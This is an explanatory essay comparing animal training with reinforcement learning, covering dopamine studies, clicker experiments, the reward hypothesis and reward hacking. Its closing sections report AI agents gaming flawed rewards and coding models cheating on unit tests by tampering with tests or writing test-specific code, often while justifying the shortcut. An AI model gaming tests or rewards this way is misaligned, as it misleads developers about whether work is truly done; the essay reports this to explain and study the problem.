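| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of up to ten minutes, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, however many drops they got. Leaving out nine of every ten trials did not slow their learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with the 60-second gap and 3.6 with the 600-second gap. The rule failed at a gap of an hour, where it predicted 1.3 trials and the mice needed 3.6.

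The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations for why the mice with long gaps learned more from each trial. Having only six trials a day wasn't the reason, because mice that had six a day at 60-second gaps learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50. Keeping the mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after six trials at 60-second gaps made no significant difference. How often the mice heard sounds didn't explain it either, because playing a different, meaningless tone about once a minute during the long gaps didn't slow learning.

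To separate the time between rewards from the time between tones, the team left out half the rewards at random and kept the tones a minute apart. The mice now learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. They had heard about as many tones as before, so missing about 50 rewards made no difference to how soon they learned.

Burke and colleagues tried to fix the algorithm by making α proportional to the time since the last reward. The modified model fit the mice's behavior better but still needed more training time as the gaps between rewards grew. They also object that temporal-difference learning updates at every moment, so the theory gives no reason for α to depend on the time between rewards.

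### Looking back from the reward

The rival explanation starts at the reward and works backwards. Burke and colleagues call their model ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". A temporal-difference learner asks, at the click, how much food to expect. An ANCCR learner asks, when food arrives, whether a click came before it, and then turns the answer around with Bayes' rule:

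p(food | click) = p(click | food) × p(food) / p(click)

Suppose a dog hears 20 clicks in an hour and gets 10 pieces of food, each just after a click. A click came before every piece of food, so p(click | food) is 1. Food came half as often as clicks, so the chance of food after a click is 1 × 10/20 = 0.5.

The learner can revise p(click | food) only when food arrives, but it revises the other two terms all the time. The formula makes sense only if all three terms describe the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is about an hour, each piece of food should move the estimate by roughly 1/60 when food comes 60 times an hour, and by roughly 1/6 when it comes six times an hour. So when rewards come a tenth as often, the learner must learn ten times as much from each one, as the mice did.

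The two theories also make different predictions about missing rewards. In the standard temporal-difference account, once a tone has gained value, omitting its reward must produce a negative error, so the burst at the tone and the dip at the omission should develop together. In the mice that got only half their rewards, the burst appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. ANCCR predicts such a lag because, in that theory, a missing reward has no effect on the learner until it has firmly connected the tone with the water.

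Defenders of prediction errors had already tested ANCCR in a different way. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that odour A brought water 75% of the time. They then gave some mice extra water without warning, and gave others the same amount but signalled it with a new odour. The mice licked less at odour A when the extra water came without warning, but not when it was signalled. Odour A had come before half of the drops in both groups, so a measure that only looks back from the water to the odours before it can't explain the difference.

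A temporal-difference learner can account for the difference between the groups if it also assigns a value to waiting between odours. The error at odour A is the value of A minus the value of waiting. If A is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth nothing, the error is 0.75. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, and if waiting is now worth 0.3, the error falls to 0.45. When an odour announces the extra water, waiting is still worth little, so the error stays close to 0.75. The simplest version of the model has no states for the wait, so it wrongly predicts that odour A will have the same effect in every group.

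*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on this study, concludes that it reaffirms the prediction-error account. Other experiments have produced evidence against that account. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* reports an experiment with a similar design, in which the dopamine signals fit a model based on learning causes better than they fit a standard reinforcement learning model. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine bursts in rats as they learned. The rats learned which events followed which cues, but the cues before the bursts did not become valuable, as they should have if the bursts were simple prediction errors.

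The study by Qian and colleagues came out before the one on spacing, so it doesn't explain why learning depends on the time between rewards. One possible defence resembles DQN's experience replay. A mouse that waits ten minutes between drops might mentally rehearse each pairing many times, and so learn as much from one real trial as it otherwise would from ten. Burke and colleagues doubt this, because rehearsing the meaningless tones should then have interfered with learning, and they saw no interference. They accept that replay might explain the results if the brain mostly replayed rewarded events, but such a process would be much like their own model.

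Both sets of findings may be right about different parts of the process. The dopamine signal often looks like a temporal-difference error, and the brain has a circuit that can compute one. But the usual algorithms, which use a learning rate that doesn't depend on time, fail to predict how much a mouse learns from each reward.

Dogs, too, seem to learn more from each lesson when lessons are further apart. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2011 study in which Demant and colleagues taught dogs to sit and stay in a basket. Dogs trained once or twice a week reached a higher level than dogs trained daily, and dogs given one session on a training day did better than dogs given three in a row. The study controlled the number of trials, so extra practice doesn't explain these differences.

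The cause may not be the same as in the mice. The mice benefited from a longer gap between rewards, and having fewer trials per day didn't help them. They also got their water whether or not they licked, while the dogs had to learn to do something. The dogs' result doesn't mean weekly training is quicker. Ten lessons take ten weeks at one a week, so an owner in a hurry may still prefer to train every day.

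### How quickly must the reward come?

The mouse circuit offers some support for Skinner's claim about a one-second delay. With γ at 0.53 per second, a treat one second away is worth about half as much as an immediate one, and a treat three seconds away is worth 15% as much. But with γ at 0.9, a treat three seconds away keeps 73% of its value. γ also measures how much a delayed treat is worth, not how many trials an animal needs to learn from it.

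Puppies can learn with longer delays than Skinner recommended. In Gilchrist and colleagues' own experiments, the average delay before food ranged from 1.2 to 4 seconds, and most of the puppies learned. In one experiment, the puppies that learned to sit for the longest time got food with no marker, after an average delay of 3.1 seconds. No matching group got food instantly, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the delay hindered learning.

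Sometimes, though, a delay greatly slows learning. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which rats had to learn to tell things apart. Rats that got their reward five seconds late needed a median of 580 trials, while those that immediately got a signal that the reward was coming needed about 20.

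Temporal-difference learning may explain such a large gap. Suppose a rat can turn left or right, and only a right turn leads to food. After either turn, the rat waits five seconds in the same bare box, so both turns lead to the same state, and the learner gives them the same value. The state leaves out which way the rat turned, just as "tile 3" left out whether the yard dog had a ball in its mouth, even though the treat depended on it. A signal that follows only right turns splits the wait into two states, one of which leads to food. A rat that remembers its last turn could learn without the signal, but more slowly.

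If this is right, a marker should help most when nothing else in the animal's situation during the wait depends on whether it did the right thing.

### When a clicker helps

Gilchrist and colleagues ran three experiments with shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks. Each puppy had one session and got food alone, food after a click, or food after the spoken sound "chee". In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer. The required time rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row. Puppies that got food alone reached significantly longer sits than those that heard "chee". The clicker group was in between and didn't differ significantly from either.

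The second experiment tested the common belief that clickers help when the animal is far from the trainer. The 75 puppies learned to touch a cone with their noses while the trainer moved up to 5.8 metres away. The third tested precision by having 90 puppies touch particular blocks in a row of five. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups. The experiments had enough puppies to detect only medium or large effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

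Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, did find a benefit. They trained 28 young Labradors, bred for detection work, to find a target smell in a row of boxes. The reward was a ball, and half the dogs heard a click before they got it. In the final stage, each dog searched five boxes off the lead while the trainer stood about 2.5 metres away. The dog had to sit within three seconds of sniffing the right box, face it, and hold the position for two seconds. The clicker group needed 36 trials on average, and the other group needed 68.2. Five dogs, all trained without a clicker, hadn't met the standard when their sessions ran out, so the real gap may be larger.

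In earlier stages, with looser standards, the clicker made no significant difference. In a test after training, both groups found the target about equally often, but the clicker dogs were better at showing where it was. They faced the box in 92% of trials, compared with 69% for the others, and sat about 9 cm closer to it.

The obvious explanation is that the clicker made up for a slow reward. The measured delays only partly support this.

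| Experiment | Average wait for the reward, with clicker | Average wait, reward alone | Did the clicker help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilchrist and colleagues, longer sits | 2.5 s | 3.1 s | No |
| Gilchrist and colleagues, distant cone | 4.0 s | 3.0 s | No |
| Gilchrist and colleagues, chosen blocks | 1.3 s | 1.2 s | No |
| Lazarowski and colleagues, stage before last | 3.1 s | 3.5 s | Not until the final stage |

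The detection dogs in both groups waited about equally long for the ball, but the clicker group heard a click after about one second. The click should help if delay is the problem. Yet the puppies in the first two experiments waited about as long for their food, and the clicker didn't help them.

The animal's behavior during the wait may explain the difference. Some of the dogs trained without a clicker began to look up at the trainer or back away from the box to catch the ball, and the ball then rewarded them for it. One began lifting a paw. A click arrived before most of this could happen. In the second and third experiments, the trainer fed the puppies right at the cone or block, which kept them in the right place. The puppies may also have had an unintended marker, since a trainer's reach for a treat signals that food is coming. Skinner told his readers to sound the cricket without any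 such movement.

This explanation still needs a direct test. The detection dogs were older than the puppies, trained over many sessions, and worked with an experienced professional. That trainer also knew which dogs were in which group. Gilchrist and colleagues propose varying the delay before the click separately from the delay before the food.

Paredes-Ramos and colleagues compared a clicker with the words "very good" in 20 piglets. The clicker group needed fewer repetitions to learn to fetch an object, mainly at the harder steps. But when the piglets had to choose between a rewarded object and a new one, the clicker group chose correctly less often. No piglets were trained with food alone, so the experiment can't show whether either marker was better than none.

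### Missing rewards and punishments

In temporal-difference learning, a click should lose its value once the reward stops following it. In a final session of ten trials, Lazarowski and colleagues withheld the ball from all the dogs but kept clicking for those that had trained with a clicker. These dogs reported the target 98% of the time, with no decline over the session. The others averaged 85% and got worse as the session went on. With α at 0.5, ten unrewarded clicks would have removed nearly all of the click's value. If the dogs learn by this rule at all, their learning rate must be far lower. The test compared dogs that heard clicks with dogs that got no feedback, so it doesn't show that clicker-trained habits last longer when the clicks stop too.

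Leaving out rewards has drawbacks. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that frequent clicks without a reward can put an animal in a bad mood, and they cite an experiment by Kalafut and colleagues in which a trained behaviour broke down when only some clicks led to a reward. The mice that got water after half the tones learned more from each reward, but two of the ten never learned to lick at the tone. By the end, the other eight licked less than half as often as mice that got water every time.

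The dopamine response to the tone was about as large in mice that got half the rewards as in those that got every reward. The simple account doesn't predict this result either, because halving the rewards halved the water the tone predicted and so should have roughly halved the error at the tone. The comparison included only six mice in one group and five in the other.

In a reward function, a punishment is just a negative number. Animals also learn from punishments and rewards in some similar ways. Burke and colleagues found that mice learned to freeze at a sound after a third as many electric shocks when the shocks came three times as far apart. The same rule holds for rewards. But in the monkey recordings, puffs of air to the hand didn't set off the usual dopamine bursts, and very few dopamine neurons responded to signals of something unpleasant, so the brain may handle punishments partly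 by other means.

Punishment may affect a dog's mood as well as the punished behaviour. Researchers study this with a judgement bias test. A dog first learns that a bowl in one place contains food and a bowl in another place doesn't. The experimenter then puts the bowl somewhere in between. A dog that runs to it quickly seems to expect food, which researchers interpret as optimism. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies that used such tests and reports a significant difference between dogs trained with aversive methods and dogs trained with rewards (Z = −2.38, p = 0.017). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

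That is weak evidence about punishment itself. The studies that compared training methods didn't assign dogs to a method at random, and owners who choose harsh methods may have more difficult dogs or differ in other ways. The test is also unreliable. The same dog often gets different results on different days, and in one study of 16 Labradors, skill at learning locations accounted for 56% of the variation in running times. The test also doesn't measure how fast dogs learn. Gilchrist and colleagues cite a study comparing rewards with punishment in which dogs' learning differed significantly between professional trainers who followed the same instructions.

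### The raccoon that kept its coins

In 1961, Breland and Breland reported in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* that animals often don't settle on whatever earns a reward, although explanations based on timing, spacing and markers depend on their doing so. The couple had used rewards to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television. Most of this training worked, but some animals learned a task and then got steadily worse at it.

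The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box in return for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled the coin back out and clutched it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins at a time, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. It did this more and more, even though it got no food for it, and the Brelands had to give up their plan for a display with a piggy bank.

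Pigs had the same trouble with large wooden coins. At first a pig would run back and forth, carrying four or five coins to the bank for each reward. After some weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. In the end a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and didn't earn enough food in a day. This happened with one pig after another, and making them hungrier made it worse.

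The Brelands called this instinctive drift. When a trained behaviour resembles an instinctive one, the animal tends to slip into the instinctive one, even if this delays or loses the reward. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, which can remove the shell, and pigs root for food. About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide began dragging the capsules into their cage and hammering them on the floor, as a chicken might break open a seed pod.

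Under Q-learning, the policy should instead move towards the best one with practice and stay there. The pigs had already found a better policy and abandoned it. Rooting also delayed the food, which lowered the return if γ was below 1.

Perhaps rooting is itself rewarding to pigs. The food would then be only part of a pig's reward function, and a slow pig may be maximising a total that the trainer can't see. But a hungrier pig should then care more about the food and root less, and the Brelands saw hungrier pigs root more.

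A second explanation fits the effect of hunger better. Schultz and colleagues note that a cue that predicts a reward tends to draw an animal towards it, much as the reward does. The coins had come to predict food, so a pig may root at them whether or not rooting earns it anything. Hunger would strengthen this response, and withholding food for rooting wouldn't remove it as long as the coins still eventually led to food. In Q-learning, by contrast, a prediction affects behaviour only by helping the agent choose between actions. The Brelands' report can't show which explanation is right, because it consists of examples picked more or less at random, with no control groups.

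Unlike a Q-table full of zeros, an animal already has tendencies when training starts. The Brelands blamed their failures partly on three assumptions they had taken from psychology: that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached equally well to any signal.

The Brelands learned to plan around instinct. They once wanted chickens to just stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half scratched at it instead, so the Brelands added a four-note tune and presented the scratching as a dance.

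## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Trainers and programmers who use rewards assume that rewards can express what they want. In 2004 Richard Sutton stated this assumption explicitly as the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, a single number received at each step. If an owner wants a dog that is safe, quick and friendly, that number has to combine all three qualities.

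*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further, suggesting that abilities such as perception, memory and language arise because an agent needs them to earn reward in a complicated world. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Even a reward of 1 for every round pebble collected might lead an agent to study the tides, make tools and set up a pebble-collecting company. As part of its evidence, the paper cites AlphaZero, a program that learned every aspect of Go from a reward that depended only on whether it won. The paper calls its general claim a conjecture and gives no guarantee of how long such learning would take.

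Either claim could be true without the other. The pebble collector might become very intelligent even if some goals can't be written as rewards. Sutton's hypothesis is the one that matters to a trainer who already knows what the dog should do.

### A dog that must not turn round

"Goals and purposes" is too vague a phrase to prove anything about. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, replaced it with three kinds of task:

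- a set of acceptable policies, such as every route home that avoids the flower bed
- an ordering of policies, in which going home is best, sleeping on tile 1 is tolerable and digging is worst
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions, such as "reach the door in under thirty moves, or failing that the porch in under twenty"

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

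Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task there are examples that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction". Suppose the four tiles form a ring around the house, so that a clockwise step from tile 4 leads to tile 1. The dog starts on tile 1 and may circle either way, but it must never turn round. It has two moves on each of the four tiles, so there are 16 policies, and only two are acceptable.

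The owner might try giving a treat whenever the dog crosses the line between tiles 4 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a dog that circles anticlockwise crosses on its first move and every fourth move after that, for a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91. A dog that steps back and forth over the line gets a treat on every move, for a return of 10. If the owner rewards every step equally, all 16 policies earn 10.

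No other Markov reward works either. Suppose a reward makes both ways of circling optimal. A dog circling clockwise visits every tile, so moving clockwise must be a best move on every tile. Otherwise, the dog could raise its return by changing its move somewhere. The same is true of moving anticlockwise. The two moves therefore have equal Q-values on every tile, so all 16 policies are optimal, including pacing between tiles 1 and 2.

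Allowing one direction to score slightly more than the other doesn't solve the problem if both must still beat the other 14 policies. If clockwise is best, the anticlockwise dog can do better, so there must be at least one tile where switching its move raises its return. A dog that makes only that switch turns round on that tile, so its policy is unacceptable but scores higher than the acceptable anticlockwise policy.

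The difficulty is that "tile 2" doesn't record which way the dog was going. As with the dog and the ball, we can fix this by adding the missing fact to the state. "Tile 2, arrived clockwise" and "tile 2, arrived anticlockwise" become separate states, and the owner gives a reward of 1 for each move that continues in the same direction as the last. A dog that never turns round earns nothing on its first move and 1 on every later move, for a return of 9. Turning round once, on the second move, reduces the return to 8.1, and a turn at any other time also lowers it.

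Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check. For a given policy, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards. In the original yard, the return for walking straight home is

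R(1, right) + 0.9 R(2, right) + 0.81 R(3, right) + 0.729 R(4, right)

where R(1, right) is the reward for moving right from tile 1, and so on. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard method called linear programming finds numbers that satisfy all the inequalities, or shows that there are none. For a set of acceptable policies, it only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

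If the rewards can be any numbers, the test runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But if the rewards must come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. The designer also has to know the environment, because two yards may each have a suitable reward for the same task even though no single reward works in both.

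### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They described a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among gambles on histories. They proved that a suitable reward exists exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

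| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The owner can rank any two outcomes or likes them equally | The owner can compare a friendly dog with an obedient one |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | If fetching beats sitting and sitting beats barking, fetching beats barking |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one keeps their order | If fetching beats sitting, a coin toss between fetching and a nap beats one between sitting and a nap |
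| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Some chance of fetching, with barking otherwise, is as good as certain sitting |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same move first multiplies the gap between two futures by a factor that depends only on that move | If fetching beats sitting by 10, it beats it by 9 when the dog must first cross a tile |

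An owner whose preferences broke transitivity could lose money without limit by repeating a cycle of swaps that led back to the start and paying a little for each one. Independence is more doubtful. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) cites the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which people's preferences can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's behaviour may be irrational even when their goals are not.

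The first four axioms guarantee that every history h has a utility, u(h), and that the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The fifth adds that, for any move t and any two futures A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, in which nothing happens, its utility is 0 and the equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A)

If we call u(t) the reward for the move, this is the formula for the return, with a discount factor that may vary from move to move. Bowling and colleagues have since had the theorem checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

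The circling dog breaks the fifth axiom. On its own, a clockwise step from tile 2 is as good as an anticlockwise one, so the gap between them is 0. If a clockwise step comes first, only one of the two futures involves turning round, so the gap is no longer 0. Under the axiom, an earlier step can only multiply the gap by a factor, which would leave it at 0. A reward based on the dog's entire history would need only the first four axioms, but someone would have to keep track of that history.

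### A dog that must never bite

Suppose an owner insists that the dog must never bite a child, whatever the gain elsewhere. This goal breaks continuity, which requires some gamble between an excellent walk and a bite to be exactly as good as an ordinary walk. The owner prefers the ordinary walk if the gamble carries any chance of a bite, even one in a billion, and prefers the excellent walk only when that chance is exactly 0. No gamble is therefore exactly as good as the ordinary walk.

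A large penalty doesn't reproduce this preference. If an ordinary walk is worth 1, an excellent walk 2 and a bite −1,000,000, the dog will accept a bite risk of just under one in a million for the better walk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proved that two numbers are enough when one outcome is infinitely bad and the other axioms hold. The agent compares policies by their probability of avoiding that outcome and uses the ordinary return only to break ties. Researchers call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

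Whether anyone needs the second number depends on the environment. If the ordinary walk is safe and the excellent one carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a bite, a penalty of 1,000 is enough to keep the dog on the ordinary walk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment, and that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon. Few owners really have such a goal. If every outing carried some tiny risk of a bite, a dog with this goal would never leave the house, however much it enjoyed the park.

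### Limits and several rewards

Engineers often set a limit instead of a penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within bounds. For example, a trainer might allow a dog to bark at most once a day on average.

| | Barks | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 4 |
| Park | 2 | 10 |
| Nap | 0 | 0 |

The owner prefers the garden to the park, because the park breaks the limit. But if the owner mixes each equally with a nap, the garden mixture is worth 2, while the park mixture is worth 5 and averages exactly one bark, so the owner prefers the park mixture. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate continuity too.

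The best plan here is to toss a fair coin each day to choose between the park and a nap. A limit on average noise is an ordinary goal, but no fixed fine for barking makes the dog follow that plan. The dog always goes to the park if the fine is below 5 per bark and always naps if it is above 5. At exactly 5, it has no reason to prefer one mixture of the two over another.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues for keeping several rewards separate. Its main technical objection is to combining them in a weighted sum. Suppose one walk scores 10 for exercise and 0 for calm, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two walks gets at least 5, while the third gets only 4. But an owner who cares most about the worse of the two scores would want the third walk. The paper adds that an agent with separate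 rewards can learn about all of them at once, so it can adapt quickly if the owner's priorities change. It also cites animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, which can wait for hours, and pain, which needs an immediate response.

The objection to weighted sums doesn't rule out a single reward, because the owner could give one reward at the end of each walk, equal to the lower of the two scores, provided the state includes both scores so far. Silver and colleagues had already argued that solutions to specialised problems, such as those with several objectives, seldom generalise, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that several rewards are the general case, since a single reward is a list of length one.

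Bowling and colleagues give defenders of a single reward a better answer. A goal that truly needs several numbers must break at least one of the axioms, so anyone who claims a goal needs them has to say which axiom it breaks and why. That is easy for the barking limit and harder for a taxi, because it trades off safety, punctuality and energy use on every trip. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to reject goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

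Researchers still disagree about how much this settles. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) regards the hypothesis as settled on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the hypothesis a barrier to progress and proposes replacing rewards with goals and constraints, partly because it is hard to see what a reward-maximising agent is doing. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to a language for expressing preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. They also describe 2025 work on goals such as keeping a total within a range. For example, an owner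 may want a dog to eat between five and eight treats a day, so the value of the next treat depends on how many the dog has already had.

### Knowing that a reward exists

So a single reward can express many goals, especially if the state includes enough memory. But an owner can know that a suitable reward exists without knowing what it is. The test by Abel and colleagues can construct one, but the owner must first fully describe the environment and say which policies are acceptable. A yard of 100 tiles with two moves on each allows about 10³⁰ policies.

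Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for constructing the reward, this time from preferences. It ranks every move done once and every move done twice, then searches for the odds at which each of these options is as good as a gamble between the best and the worst of them. In the four-tile yard, that means ranking the eight moves and their repetitions. For a robot with a camera, the list would be too long to be practical, and few people could give precise and consistent odds even for the yard. In practice, designers guess the rewards, and an agent may then earn a high return without doing what they wanted.

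## What happens when the reward differs from what the trainer wants?

A trainer who wants a quiet dog gives it a treat whenever it stops barking. A dog that barks and stops three times a minute earns three treats a minute, and a dog that never barks earns none. Each treat seems right at the time, because the dog has just gone quiet. But a dog can't stop barking unless it has started, so the treats also reward barking.

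The dog has found a positive reward cycle, like the yard dog that paced for treats. The trainer could break the cycle by waiting for a full minute of silence before giving each treat. The dog would then earn one treat a minute if it stayed silent and none if it kept barking.

Parents can make the same mistake. Skinner ended his article on animal training with the example of a child who seems to enjoy annoying its parents. A busy mother tends to ignore the child's quiet calls and answer the loud ones, so the calls get louder on average. Once she gets used to the new level, she answers only louder calls, much as the trainer in the head-raising lesson kept choosing a higher line on the wall. An unpleasant tone also gets her attention more easily, so the child learns to use one. Skinner's remedy was for her to answer most calls made in an acceptable voice and never to answer the annoying ones.

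The mother wants a pleasant child and the trainer wants a quiet dog. These are their intended objectives, whether or not anyone has written them down. The child and the dog learn from a proxy reward, which is the reward actually used to stand in for the intended objective. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective. The learner can do this without knowing that it is doing anything wrong. For example, OpenAI once trained a model with a reward meant to give it a "nerdy" personality. The reward unintentionally favored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to bring them up constantly.

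### The Newfoundland in the Seine

The best-known animal example is probably not true. *The Dog Who Kept Pushing Kids Into A River* (Felton, 2022) retells a 1908 *New York Times* story headlined "Dog a fake hero". In the story, a Newfoundland pulled a child out of the Seine in Paris and got a large piece of beef. More children fell in over the following days, and the dog got more meat for each rescue. People eventually discovered that the dog was knocking the children into the water.

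Felton advises readers to be skeptical of the story. Its details vary between tellings. In *News Items*, a May 1908 column in the New Zealand newspaper *Colonist*, the dog is on the probationary staff of the Paris police, who dismiss it in disgrace. In Webster Parish Journal's *The Newfoundland Hero* (2025), the police work out what happened by questioning three children separately.

The plot is also at least 23 years older. *Another Dog Story*, published in the Taranaki Herald on 5 June 1885, describes a Newfoundland that rescued a boy from Lake Ontario. The other children took the dog to a confectioner's and fed it cakes. The next day they only stroked it, so it crept up behind a child at the end of the pier, pushed the child in and brought it back to shore. The newspaper credited a correspondent of the *Spectator*, who placed the pier near Kingston, New York, which is on the Hudson River,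 far from the lake. The story is weak evidence about real dogs, but it is a clear example of a bad proxy, because the food rewarded rescues when the parents wanted their children not to drown.

### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

Even a proxy that is close to the intended objective can lead to such problems. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning any policy that may choose actions at random, then two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so it can't teach the agent anything.

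Suppose a dog by the gate can stay silent, whine or bark. The owner values these at 10, 9 and 0, but gives 10, 1 and 0 treats for them. If the dog always does the same thing, silence is best and barking is worst on both scales. If it is silent half the time and barks the other half, it averages 5 on both scales. A dog that switches from whining to this mixture raises its average treats from 1 to 5, but the average value of its behaviour to the owner falls from 9 to 5.

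A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. If each policy is a point on a map, the policies that give the owner the same value therefore lie along a straight line, like a contour line for height, and so do the policies that earn the same number of treats. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, then from almost any point the dog can change its policy to earn more treats while giving the owner less value. If the lines are parallel, ranking the policies by treats gives either the same order as ranking them by value or the reverse order, where more treats always mean less value. The only other possibility is that every policy earns the same number of treats or gives the owner the same value.

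The theorem shows that a bad trade exists, but not that the learner will make it. In the example, the dog earns the most treats by always staying silent, which is also what the owner wants most. The result also depends on letting the learner mix behaviours. A dog that had to pick one of the three behaviours and stick to it would have no bad trade available.

### Why a harder search makes it worse

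Suppose a dog barks at passers-by in one of three ways. Before training, it barks until the person is long gone 50% of the time. The trainer has given up and gone indoors by then, so the dog earns no treats, and the owner values this behavior at 0. The dog barks once and stops 49.9% of the time, which earns one treat and is worth 1 to the owner. The remaining 0.1% of the time, it keeps barking and stopping for the rest of the afternoon, which earns three treats but is worth −5 to the owner.

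Suppose training multiplies the weight of each behaviour by some factor for every treat it earns, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. A larger factor makes training favour the behaviours that earn more treats more strongly.

| Factor per treat | Chance of barking all afternoon | Average treats | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
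| 10 | 15% | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 64% | 2.26 | −2.83 |
| 100 | 95% | 2.90 | −4.71 |

A little training helps, because it mostly replaces long barking with a single bark. With more training, the dog keeps earning more treats but ends up behaving worse than it did at the start. A trainer who counted only treats would see improvement in every row of the table.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI expected the agent to finish the race, but it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. The agent scored higher on average than human players without finishing the race.

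In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the effect of ability more systematically. They trained agents on flawed rewards in several simulated tasks, varying factors such as the size of the neural network and the length of training. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly once the agents passed a certain level of ability. One traffic controller, rewarded for the cars' average speed, learned to stop cars from joining the motorway so that those already on it could drive fast.

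### How often language models cheat

The unit tests that developers use to reward coding models are a proxy for working code. A model can pass by writing code that works only on those tests, by tampering with the tests, or by finding someone else's solution.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, added different instructions to a prompt that had led to reward hacking in 80% of attempts. With "Please do not cheat", the rate stayed at 80%. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. It was 70% with each of two other additions, one of them a long appeal saying that the work would help to fight Alzheimer's disease. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports these results.

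Other tests have found much lower rates. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for the worst model. In 72% of the cheating cases, the model wrote out a reason, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

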